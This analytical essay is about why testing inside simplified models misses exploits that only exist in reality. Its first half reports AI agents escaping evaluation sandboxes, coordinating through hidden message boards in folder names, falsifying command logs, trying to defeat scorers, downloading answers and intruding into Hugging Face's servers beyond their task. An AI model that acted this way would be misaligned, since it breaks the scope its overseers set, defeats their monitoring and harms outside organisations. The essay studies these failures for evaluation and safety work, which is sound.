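By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around then, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic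 brought the server down.

This led to a fuller investigation. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. It also withdrew the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaws it had found and restricted the requests that agents could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had again reached the internet and were again leaving messages, this time in folder names. The permissions needed to install a package also let agents create folders, with names long enough to hold a sentence.

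The repair had removed one way of writing a message. A shared server has many things that one agent can change and another can see, and agents can use any of them to communicate. METR found that the agents also left messages in other parts of the server and, less often, on outside services.

Rebuilding the server also could not undo what the agents had learned in training. Most of the activity in July came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI notes that this model's training overlapped with the period when the message board and internet access were available.

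According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or understand how much the communication mattered. Some of the company's staff had seen the channel in use six weeks before 8 July.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents after the restart, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main message board by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

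The agents divided up the work. One with a large remaining budget took over notes from another agent with the same task, then assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the rest. Others arranged for information to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, although a tester would normally assume that an agent's influence ends with its run.

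On 10 July, an agent found working login details for accounts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Somebody had left them exposed on the public internet. The agent posted them to the board. The next day, agents found flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running commands on its servers. Within 13 hours of the first command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

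Many of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July. METR does not know why, so the point at which the attack faded is weak evidence of how far it would have gone. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about different activity on its own systems.

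### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the evaluation, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

OpenAI says these tasks contributed significantly to models probing their sandboxes. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

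METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. If the same share applies to the tasks, about 270 to 360 of them cannot be solved that way, yet agents have at some point given a correct answer to at least 70 of those. Either the estimate is too high, or agents got some of those answers by an unintended route.

Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their activity records for signs of cheating. METR understands that OpenAI's version had no such check, so any agent with a calculated flag could have submitted it and passed.

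OpenAI had not accounted for a channel in the test environment, and the agents also misunderstood the test, because they believed it had a safeguard that did not exist. They put most of their effort into trying to get around this safeguard by replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying their records or interfering with the scoring.

METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had given a different reason in its first public account on 21 July, writing that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Its later technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) treat the question as disputed in *Benchmark Contamination*.

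METR's explanation fits the evidence better. Agents that could already calculate their flags had little reason to steal them. The busiest coordinator sent agents to look for signs that Hugging Face's machines helped run the ExploitGym targets, and it seemed to lose interest once they found no connection. If METR is right, moving the answers to a safer place would not have prevented the attack.

The agents' written reasoning shows they knew they were exceeding their instructions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, quote one agent that acknowledged the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

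### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed records of the research model's training using the models' *chains of thought*, the text they write while working through a problem. In the part of one training run that OpenAI reports, agents probed the infrastructure outside their tasks increasingly often.

Some of this probing had earned rewards. One training task told an agent to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found a program with more privileges than it should have had, took full control of the machine and changed the time, and it received the reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software it could test but not see. It got into where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded for a perfect match.

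The same kind of selection preserved Sims's twitching swimmers, but these exploits worked on real machines. Each broken or impossible training task rewarded agents for looking outside the task. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks but cannot catch them all at the scale of its training runs.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during training, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from exercises that rewarded agents for using an official tool to work together.

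After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the tendency fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products, instead of the brief, generic instructions OpenAI gives research models. This figure may describe a favourable case, since the reported claim is that the tendency "can" drop this far.

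A hundredfold drop is large, but the number of runs also matters. If one agent in 50 would attack under the research setup, 600 out of 30,000 would, and a hundredfold drop would leave six. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and a single agent found the Hugging Face logins. A few agents might still do damage, although they would have far fewer others to recruit.

Agents in ordinary use also exploit such gaps. Lu and Bengio recount news reports of an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his personal agent, which ran on an Anthropic Claude model, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

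### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

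OpenAI limited their scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes.

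The investigation is therefore good evidence for the size of the message board, the course of the attack and the agents' reasons for it. OpenAI is the only source for the events in May, the rise in probing during training and the hundredfold reduction. The count of 198 unsolved tasks comes only from OpenAI too, although METR also found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

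Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), too much for three people to read. The three gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so METR warns that its account of the agents' deception may be too charitable.

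The two reports seem to conflict on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their commands. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had made the record differ from what it had run. The reports may be referring to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. The falsifications METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but it cannot rule out subtler ones.

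Angulo and colleagues argue that a transcript is poor evidence of whether an agent has left its sandbox, because an agent that has broken out may also have altered the transcript. They recommend recording separately whether anything outside the sandbox was monitoring its boundary.

### Answers left within reach

In September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported similar behaviour in a much larger and more routine operation. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One unit of the platform starts about three million sandboxes on a typical day.

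DeepSeek's agents looked for answers inside and outside the sandbox. Inside, they searched the logs of the platform's own control software for leftover solutions and tried to send that software commands that appeared to come from the user. The platform needed this software in every sandbox to run commands and collect results, but it was not part of any task. Outside, agents looked for servers they could reach and used package services to download existing versions of the software they were supposed to write. In some cases, a newer release of the package they were working on contained the answer.

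Here a package service undermined the test while working as intended. The task's designer had assumed that an agent would install tools from it, but a public collection of software also contains finished solutions to many programming exercises, and copied code passes the same tests as original code. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking only the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved a task in the intended way.

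DeepSeek responded by restricting which files and internal connections an agent can use, even when the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. One agent then tried to get round the restrictions with an obscure file operation, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. DeepSeek also gives each task a list of the network services it may contact and blocks everything else. This blocks the unexpected servers, but if a package service is on the list, agents can still use its other functions. Huang and colleagues say their controls address only part of the problem, and they don't report how often agents cheated before or after adding them.

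Agents damaged DeepSeek's platform even when they weren't cheating. One searched every file on its machine and triggered a fault that crashed the operating system. Another sent its attack to the wrong computer and crashed its own. A third ran a command that never stops printing, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output. The designers had assumed that ordinary commands were harmless to the equipment.

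Angulo and colleagues treat answers that an agent obtains during a test as a separate form of contamination. Testers usually worry that a model has seen the questions in its training data, so they keep the questions secret. Secrecy does not help if the agent can find the answer in its sandbox, look it up online or break out of the sandbox to get it. Whether this happens depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out in advance. But the category has proved hard to apply. When two outside coders used the scheme to assess published evaluations, their agreement on this form of contamination fell below the standard that Angulo and colleagues had set beforehand.

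Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting hidden random values in places an honest agent has no reason to visit. If one of these values turns up in an agent's work, the tester knows the agent has been there and can throw out the score. The method can reveal the use of a channel nobody has thought of, but only if the channel leads to a planted value. It would not have revealed messages in folder names.

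### Models that were told they were offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The tasks were "capture the flag" exercises like those in ExploitGym, set in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner that helped run the tests.

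The connection was open from the start, so the models didn't have to discover a channel. Only the tester's mistaken belief, repeated in the instructions, hid it from them. The models searched for the flag, came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Like an actor who fires a prop gun that somebody has loaded with live rounds, they did something that would have been harmless if the description they were given had been true.

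Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how likely a model is to attack real systems, because most of the evaluations were properly offline and their models had no opportunity to do so. The relevant figure would be the share of wrongly connected runs that ended in an intrusion.

A fourth incident came to light in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January. In its wider review, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about open internet connections, but the scan could have missed a channel that left no web address or similar sign in the transcript.

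All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, so they are better evidence of one false assumption that went unchecked for months than of four separate failures.

Lu and Bengio report two incidents in which a Claude model was initially deceived but later concluded that its target was probably real, which its testers did not know. In one, an older model carried on regardless, while in the other, a newer model stopped. The older model had no instructions for what to do if the description of the test was false, and nothing outside the model was in place to stop it. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the agents had internet access by design.

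## Why search inside a model cannot find what the model leaves out

OpenAI's testers believed their package server could only fetch packages. If they had built a simulator on that belief and run agents in it for years, no agent would have reached the internet, because the simulated server would have lacked the flaw that agents used on the real one. A faster computer would not have helped, because the search would still have lacked information about the real server.

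Let $\Sigma$ be the set of strategies that a system could carry out in reality. A model replaces each strategy $\sigma$ with a description $\phi(\sigma)$, which leaves out some details, and scores the description with a function $f$. The strategy's real score is $J(\sigma)$. If two strategies differ only in something the model omits, then

$$\phi(\sigma_1) = \phi(\sigma_2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(\phi(\sigma_1)) = f(\phi(\sigma_2)),$$

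however far apart $J(\sigma_1)$ and $J(\sigma_2)$ may be. In the storeroom simulator, every cart that drives up to the panel and waits there gets the same score whatever its pulse rate, although one of those rates would open the real door. Other strategies have no description at all. A real cart could wait for a member of staff to open the door and then follow them through. The simulator contains no staff, so $\phi$ has no value for this strategy and $f$ never scores it.

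Suppose there are two storerooms, one with a door in the panel and one with a solid panel. The programmer who left out the door would write the same simulator for both. Given the same random numbers, a search in that simulator will try the same carts in the same order, receive the same scores and return the same winner for either storeroom, so its result cannot show which storeroom is the real one. This is true whether the search is a short evolutionary run or tries every possible controller.

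The argument applies only to what a search learns from simulated scores. An optimizer may have other knowledge, such as a language model trained on text about automatic doors. The simulator also runs on a real computer, which a search can exploit, as the evolved program did when it deleted its harness's answer files. A search can also stumble on a strategy that the simulated score doesn't favor. If the pulse rate doesn't affect that score, the winning cart's rate is an accident, and it may happen to be the one that opens the door as the cart drives past.

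### Ten switches and an eleventh condition

A tester is checking a machine with ten on/off switches. The tester's model includes only the switches, so it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings. The tester tries them all and finds no failure. But the machine behaves differently when a pump next door is running, which nobody thought relevant, so there are really 2,048 cases, and the search covered only half of them. If the machine fails only when the pump is on and the switches are in one particular arrangement, repeating the search with the pump off will never reveal the failure.

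Each further on/off condition the model omits halves the coverage. With ten omitted conditions, a complete search of the model covers 1,024 cases out of 1,048,576, or about 0.1%.

Most systems have too many settings to try them all, so testers take a sample. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

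$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, but it applies only to the conditions the tester drew the trials from. Suppose the pump was off throughout the tests but runs 5% of the time in normal use. The tests put no limit on how often the machine fails with the pump on, so the overall failure rate could be as high as $0.95\,p_{\max} + 0.05$.

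| Trials without a failure | Bound with the pump off | Bound in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 5.94% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5.09% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.00% |

The bound also assumes that conditions in use arise at random, as they did in the tests. An optimizer that chooses the conditions can break this assumption even inside the model. If a machine has 20 modelled switches and fails in one of the 1,048,576 arrangements, 3,000 random trials will miss the failure 99.7% of the time. An optimizer that benefits from the failure may choose that arrangement directly.

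### Too little search and missing representation

In the 20-switch machine, the model includes the bad arrangement, but the tester has not reached it yet. A stronger optimizer searching inside the model could find it. In the pump example, the model does not represent the exploit, so no amount of optimization inside the model will find it.

An experiment on programming agents shows how one of the two shortfalls can occur without the other. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Each agent had a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run any number of times. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining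 tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

The visible tests are a model of how people will use the program. Two programs that pass all of them get the same score, even if one fails when a user combines two features. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, a widely used agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler.

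More search did not reliably close the gap. The gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and the worst cases often got worse as the search went on. Stronger models had smaller gaps even though their visible scores were almost the same as those of weaker models, so the visible score can't explain the difference. The stronger models presumably made better use of information outside the score, namely the specification and what they had learned about building software.

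Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent scores well without doing what the user wanted. That seems too broad, because a weak model that honestly tries to build a kernel and fails will also do worse on the harder tests. The results still show that a near-perfect score on the visible tests is weak evidence that the agent built what the user wanted, whatever the agent was trying to do.

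### What a more capable optimizer adds

A more capable system can search a model more thoroughly, and in the real world it can also use more channels. A cart with an infrared sensor can detect things that a blind cart cannot. A cart that can set its pulse rate precisely can trigger devices that a cruder one would set off only by luck. An agent that understands automatic doors does not have to find the right rate by trial and error.

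The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of effects a system can produce. Ten effects can be combined in 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 40 effects can be combined in 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Nearly all of these combinations will be useless, but a tester who wants to rule out exploits case by case has to consider them all.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides the classic evidence that capability matters. The researchers trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings. They made the agents more capable through changes such as larger networks, longer training, finer control of actions and better observations, and compared the flawed reward with the intended one. As the networks grew, the intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them.

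In one traffic simulator, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks merged, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down, but the stopped car made no progress. In the same simulator, giving agents more precise control of acceleration also lowered the intended reward, while the flawed reward stayed about the same. In a simulated epidemic, better information about infections slightly lowered the intended reward too.

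These results bear on omitted channels only by analogy. The simulator computed both rewards, so everything that went wrong was inside the model. What Pan and colleagues show is that tests on a weaker system can miss a behaviour that appears abruptly in a stronger one. (They also came across a model-only exploit. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, some agents that earned reward for surviving without shooting triggered a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.)

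In newer experiments, more capable language models do not consistently exploit more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from zero to 13.9%. The two models that never cheated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also had high task success rates, at 86% and 89%. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less on programming problems, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate when the problems were ambiguous. Its results do not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks.

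A more capable model has more ways to cheat, and its training affects whether it uses them. The OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face attack probed outside its task more as training went on. Experience within a session also matters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several games before they discovered a planted exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

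These benchmarks are also limited because they can count an exploit only if their designers have a way to recognise it, such as a planted opening or a test file that should stay unchanged. A rate of zero means the model took none of the routes the designers were monitoring. This is useful evidence about the model's inclinations, but it does not show what the model could do through a route nobody was monitoring.

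### What simulator exploits suggest about reality

Finding a model-only exploit gives a tester some evidence about the omissions that remain. It shows that the optimizer will settle on a strange strategy if it scores well, and that the people who built the simulator made at least one mistake. If they got the collision routine wrong, for example, they may also have left out a door.

An invented example shows roughly how useful this is. Suppose half of all simulators come from careful teams and half from careless ones. Of the careful teams' simulators, 20% have a model-only exploit and 10% leave out a usable real channel. For careless teams, the figures are 80% and 50%. Within each kind of team, the two mistakes are independent.

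Before any search, there is a 30% chance that the simulator leaves out a usable channel. If a search finds an exploit, the team was probably careless, and the chance rises to 42%. If a thorough search finds nothing, it falls to 18%. This evidence is indirect because the search tests how careful the programmers were and cannot test a channel that the simulator leaves out. Even if we were certain that the team was careful, the chance would still be 10%.

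Repairing the exploit lowers the chance even less. Checking for collisions a thousand times a second would stop carts from passing through the simulated panel, but the simulator would still have no door. Many such repairs can make a simulator look increasingly trustworthy while its list of channels stays the same.

### Simulated evolution and new sensors

Bird and Layzell reached a similar conclusion while trying to explain how organisms acquire new senses, using the mammalian ear as their example. A bone that was once part of the gill apparatus in fish later propped up the jaw, and in land animals it gradually became thinner and began to carry vibrations. It could take on this role because real bone vibrates, whatever else it does for the animal. A simulation that modeled only how the jawbone bears loads could never evolve it into an ear, however long it ran, because the simulated bone could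 not vibrate.

Bird and Layzell give two reasons why a simulation limits what can evolve. The programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor, and has to leave out most of the world because the simulation would otherwise be too slow to run. Some researchers let evolution vary the number of sensors or the size of the controller, but that only gives the search more of what the programmer has already described. Bird and Layzell argue that a device can construct a new kind of sensor only if it operates in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. The evolved radio and Pask's dish of iron threads both met these conditions.

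Bird and Layzell call such devices "epistemically autonomous", a term from the theorist Peter Cariani meaning that the experimenter has not fixed which information channels a device can use. Anyone modelling Pask's dish would have had to add a new variable when the threads became sensitive to sound, and another when a dish responded to magnetism. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* uses Cariani's classification to compare the two devices, and attributes their behaviour to their makers' relaxing of engineering constraints.

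Bird and Layzell claim only a practical impossibility, and a simulator can leave more open than most do. In *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, Tim Taylor (2003) blamed this limitation on the sharp line that programmers draw between an organism and its environment. One of his examples was Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying computer programs. Tierra evolved parasites, then immunity to parasites, but produced nothing remarkably new in a further decade of research. Its programs had a fixed set of instructions for interacting with their surroundings, and Taylor asked how one of them could ever evolve the ability to sense the computer's system time.

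Taylor's alternative was a grid of cells, each changing state by a rule that depends on its neighbours. A genome can set the states of some cells, and the activity that follows is the organism's body. In his demonstration, a genome had to respond to signals by producing activity in distant parts of the grid, but it could write only zeros and ones in one small area. It had no ready-made sensors or limbs, so to succeed it had to use the grid's own behaviour to carry information and create other cell states.

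This removes the list of channels between organism and environment, but the environment remains fixed. Everything a genome can exploit follows from the grid's rule, which, like Tierra's instructions, does not represent the computer's clock. Taylor proposed adding more physics step by step, such as conservation of matter, and noted that this was close to evolving circuits in real materials. His results were preliminary. The proposal would let a search discover uses the programmer had not foreseen for the physics in the model, but it would not supply physics the programmer had left out.

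### A finer simulator

Building a better simulator requires knowing what to add. If somebody adds the door and its sensor to the storeroom program, a search can discover the cart that opens the door. Layzell's simulated gate worked once he added the oscilloscope, but nobody knew what to add to the simulated oscillators.

A simulator also needs to contain only what could change the result, which may be very little for a slow cart with no sensors. But what could change the result depends on the optimizer. The door's sensor was irrelevant until the company had a cart that could send infrared pulses. A simulator that was adequate for one generation of a system can therefore be inadequate for the next, even if the room has not changed.

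Adding detail to the model also makes it harder to search fully. Ten more on/off conditions multiply the number of cases by 1,024, so a search that once covered every case can try only about one in a thousand. The added detail is usually still worthwhile, because a faster computer or a better optimizer can help with an incomplete search, but not with conditions the model leaves out.

### How much a model's errors can matter

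A mathematical objection comes from the *simulation lemma*, a theorem in reinforcement learning that limits how wrong a model's scores can be. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the lemma for two environments with the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that gives a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight of $\gamma^t$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every state and every policy, the environments' expected rewards may differ by at most $\epsilon_R$, and the differences between their next-state probabilities may add up to at most $\epsilon_T$.

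Let $V_s^{\pi}$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ in reality, and $\hat{V}_s^{\pi}$ the corresponding total in the model. The lemma is

$$\bigl|V_s^{\pi} - \hat{V}_s^{\pi}\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound can be very loose, because its proof in effect lets the model misplace more than 100% of the probability over a long run. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two environments still have in common. At each step they agree on at least a share $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of the next-state probability, so after $t$ steps they still agree on at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. In the worst case, the policy earns the full reward of 1 at every step in one environment. In the other, it earns $1-\epsilon_R$ on the shared part and nothing elsewhere. The difference is

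$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t - (1-\epsilon_R)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl(1-\frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\Bigr)^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

Lobel and Parr show that no smaller bound is possible, by constructing two environments that differ by exactly this amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most a policy can earn is 100. If the model's rewards are exactly right, the two bounds are:

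| $\epsilon_T$ | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 2 (the maximum) | 9,900 | 99 |

When a model's errors are small everywhere, this bound is a guarantee for every policy, including those no search has tried. It also limits the harm from training in the model, because the policy that does best in the model can fall short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound.

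The lemma doesn't apply here because the real storeroom's state includes whether the door is open, and the simulator's doesn't. The programmer could make the states match by adding a door to the simulator and keeping it shut. But when a cart by the door pulses at the right rate, the real door is certain to open and the simulated one is certain to stay shut. For that state and action, $\epsilon_T$ is 2, so the bottom row of the table applies. The lemma is still true, but it allows an error of 99 out of 100.

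A tester could easily overlook this, because few carts will pulse at that rate beside the door and the simulator's average error could therefore be tiny. The lemma, however, uses the largest error anywhere. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that the error in a policy's value is a sum of the one-step errors along the route the policy takes in reality, so errors in places the policy never visits don't count. But a tester who has only the simulator doesn't know that route.

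Lobel and Parr mention other measures, called bisimulation metrics, that can compare environments with entirely different states. Calculating one still requires a description of both environments, and a full description of the real storeroom would already include the door.

### Reasoning from outside the model

People can learn about the world without searching a model. An engineer can walk round the storeroom, see the door and ask what opens it. Layzell knew about mains hum and guarded against it before any circuit had exploited it. The formal argument allows for this because it concerns only what a search can learn from scores.

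Human foresight is incomplete, though, as Layzell found when his circuits picked up radio signals from the computers. It also depends on the designer's beliefs about what the system can do. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) uses this to explain badly specified rewards, with one model for the human's beliefs and another for the agent. People choose a reward by predicting how the agent will respond to it, so a false belief about the agent's abilities can lead them to choose badly. In some cases no reward would meet the person's expectations in both models, so a search for the "true" reward would fail. The paper proposes that the system ask questions designed to expose such mismatches.

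General principles are often more useful than lists of channels. A hand calculation of energy could have exposed Feldt's impossible brakes even if nobody knew which line of the simulator was at fault. If a storeroom is 12 metres across and a cart's top speed is 3 metres per second, no cart can cross in less than 4 seconds, whether it uses the door, follows a member of staff or does something nobody has thought of. This limit applies even to strategies that the simulator doesn't represent, and it fails only if a cart can exceed 3 metres per second, for example because the floor slopes.

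### Assuming more freedom than the system has

The speed calculation works by ignoring the panel altogether. This is a simple case of *over-approximation*, which means granting the modelled system or adversary more freedom than it has in reality, so that a guarantee in the model carries over. If $B_{\text{real}}$ is the set of things that can really happen and $B_{\text{model}}$ is a larger set that contains it, then for any property $P$,

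$$B_{\text{real}} \subseteq B_{\text{model}} \ \text{ and } \ P \text{ holds throughout } B_{\text{model}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P \text{ holds throughout } B_{\text{real}}.$$

This is the best answer to the argument from missing representation, because it doesn't require the tester to identify the missing channel. The company that relied on the panel to protect its staff could instead assume that a cart can pass through any part of the panel at any time. If the staff are safe under that assumption, they are safe from the cart that opens the door, even if the company never learns how the door works.

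The faulty collision routine accidentally allowed the same freedom by letting carts pass through the panel. This was a defect in a search for fast carts, because the winner would crash on the real floor, but the extra freedom is an advantage in a safety check. Over-approximation in effect replaces exploits that work only in reality with exploits that work only in the model, where tests can find them. Domain randomization doesn't do this because it leaves the panel solid.

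This approach leads to more cautious designs. If carts might come through the panel anywhere, the company may have to limit them to half a metre per second. Crossing the room would then take at least 24 seconds instead of 4, perhaps to prevent something that would never have happened. A tester who assumes the system has too much freedom will reject every useful design, while one who assumes too little may again leave something real out of the model. The company still has to assume that the speed limiter works and that carts can't pass through people, so it needs at least one true statement about the limits of the real system.

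### Timing attacks

Cryptographers have tried this remedy on a large scale, after finding that a correct security proof could still fail to protect a device. The proofs treat an encryption algorithm as a black box, meaning that an attacker may know how it works and see its inputs and outputs, but can't observe the calculation inside. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that an attacker could recover a whole secret key by measuring how long the calculations took.

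RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptographic systems, calculate $y^x \bmod n$, the remainder after dividing $y^x$ by $n$. The attacker can see $y$ and $n$, and $x$ is the secret key. A simple program works through the key one binary digit at a time. For each digit, it squares the running result, first multiplying it by $y$ if the digit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

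An attacker who already knows the first few digits can repeat the calculation up to that point for each message. The attacker then works out how long the next multiplication would take if the next digit were 1, and subtracts that time from the measured total. A correct guess removes some of the variation, so the remaining times are less spread out, while a wrong guess subtracts unrelated numbers and makes them more spread out. The attacker keeps the better guess and moves on to the next digit. After a mistake, later guesses stop reducing the spread, so the attacker knows to go back.

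Kocher tested this on a 120 MHz Pentium computer. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. The software handled the key's digits in pairs. With 250 timings, Kocher's theory predicted that the right guess for a pair would beat a wrong one about 84% of the time. It won in 2,168 trials, which he gives as 88.5% of 2,450. (He describes 20 groups of timings tested at 127 positions, which would make 2,540 trials and 85%.)

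The timing channel was hard to close. Kocher explains that programmers can't easily make software run in a fixed time, because compilers and memory caches introduce variations. Even if a program always answers after the same delay, its power consumption may reveal when the calculation finished. Random delays only force the attacker to collect more timings. If 1,000 timings suffice when the times vary by 10 milliseconds, random delays with a standard deviation of one second raise the number to about 10 million.

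Kocher preferred *blinding*, in which the device multiplies each message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker no longer knows the number used in the calculation, so they can't predict which multiplications will be slow. Kocher acknowledged that blinding had not been proven to prevent timing attacks.

### Proofs that allow for leaks

Rothblum (2012), in *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography*, blames the black-box model for such attacks, since the attackers had not broken any of the mathematics. Micali and Reyzin (2004), in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, had set out to replace that model with one in which the attacker can also observe the physical computation. They wanted security against a broad class of physical observations, instead of adding timing to the model and waiting for the next unexpected attack.

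Later models don't specify the channel at all. *Survey*, by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, describes an attacker who can ask any question about the secret key, choosing each one based on earlier answers, as long as the total amount of information learned stays below a limit. That information can come from timing, power consumption or a source nobody has discovered yet. Rothblum describes one encryption scheme that remains secure even if the attacker learns half the bits of the key.

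If a device leaks a little every time someone uses it, the total leakage will eventually exceed any fixed limit. In *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues therefore designed schemes that regularly update the secret key, so that the limit applies only to leakage between updates and the total can grow indefinitely.

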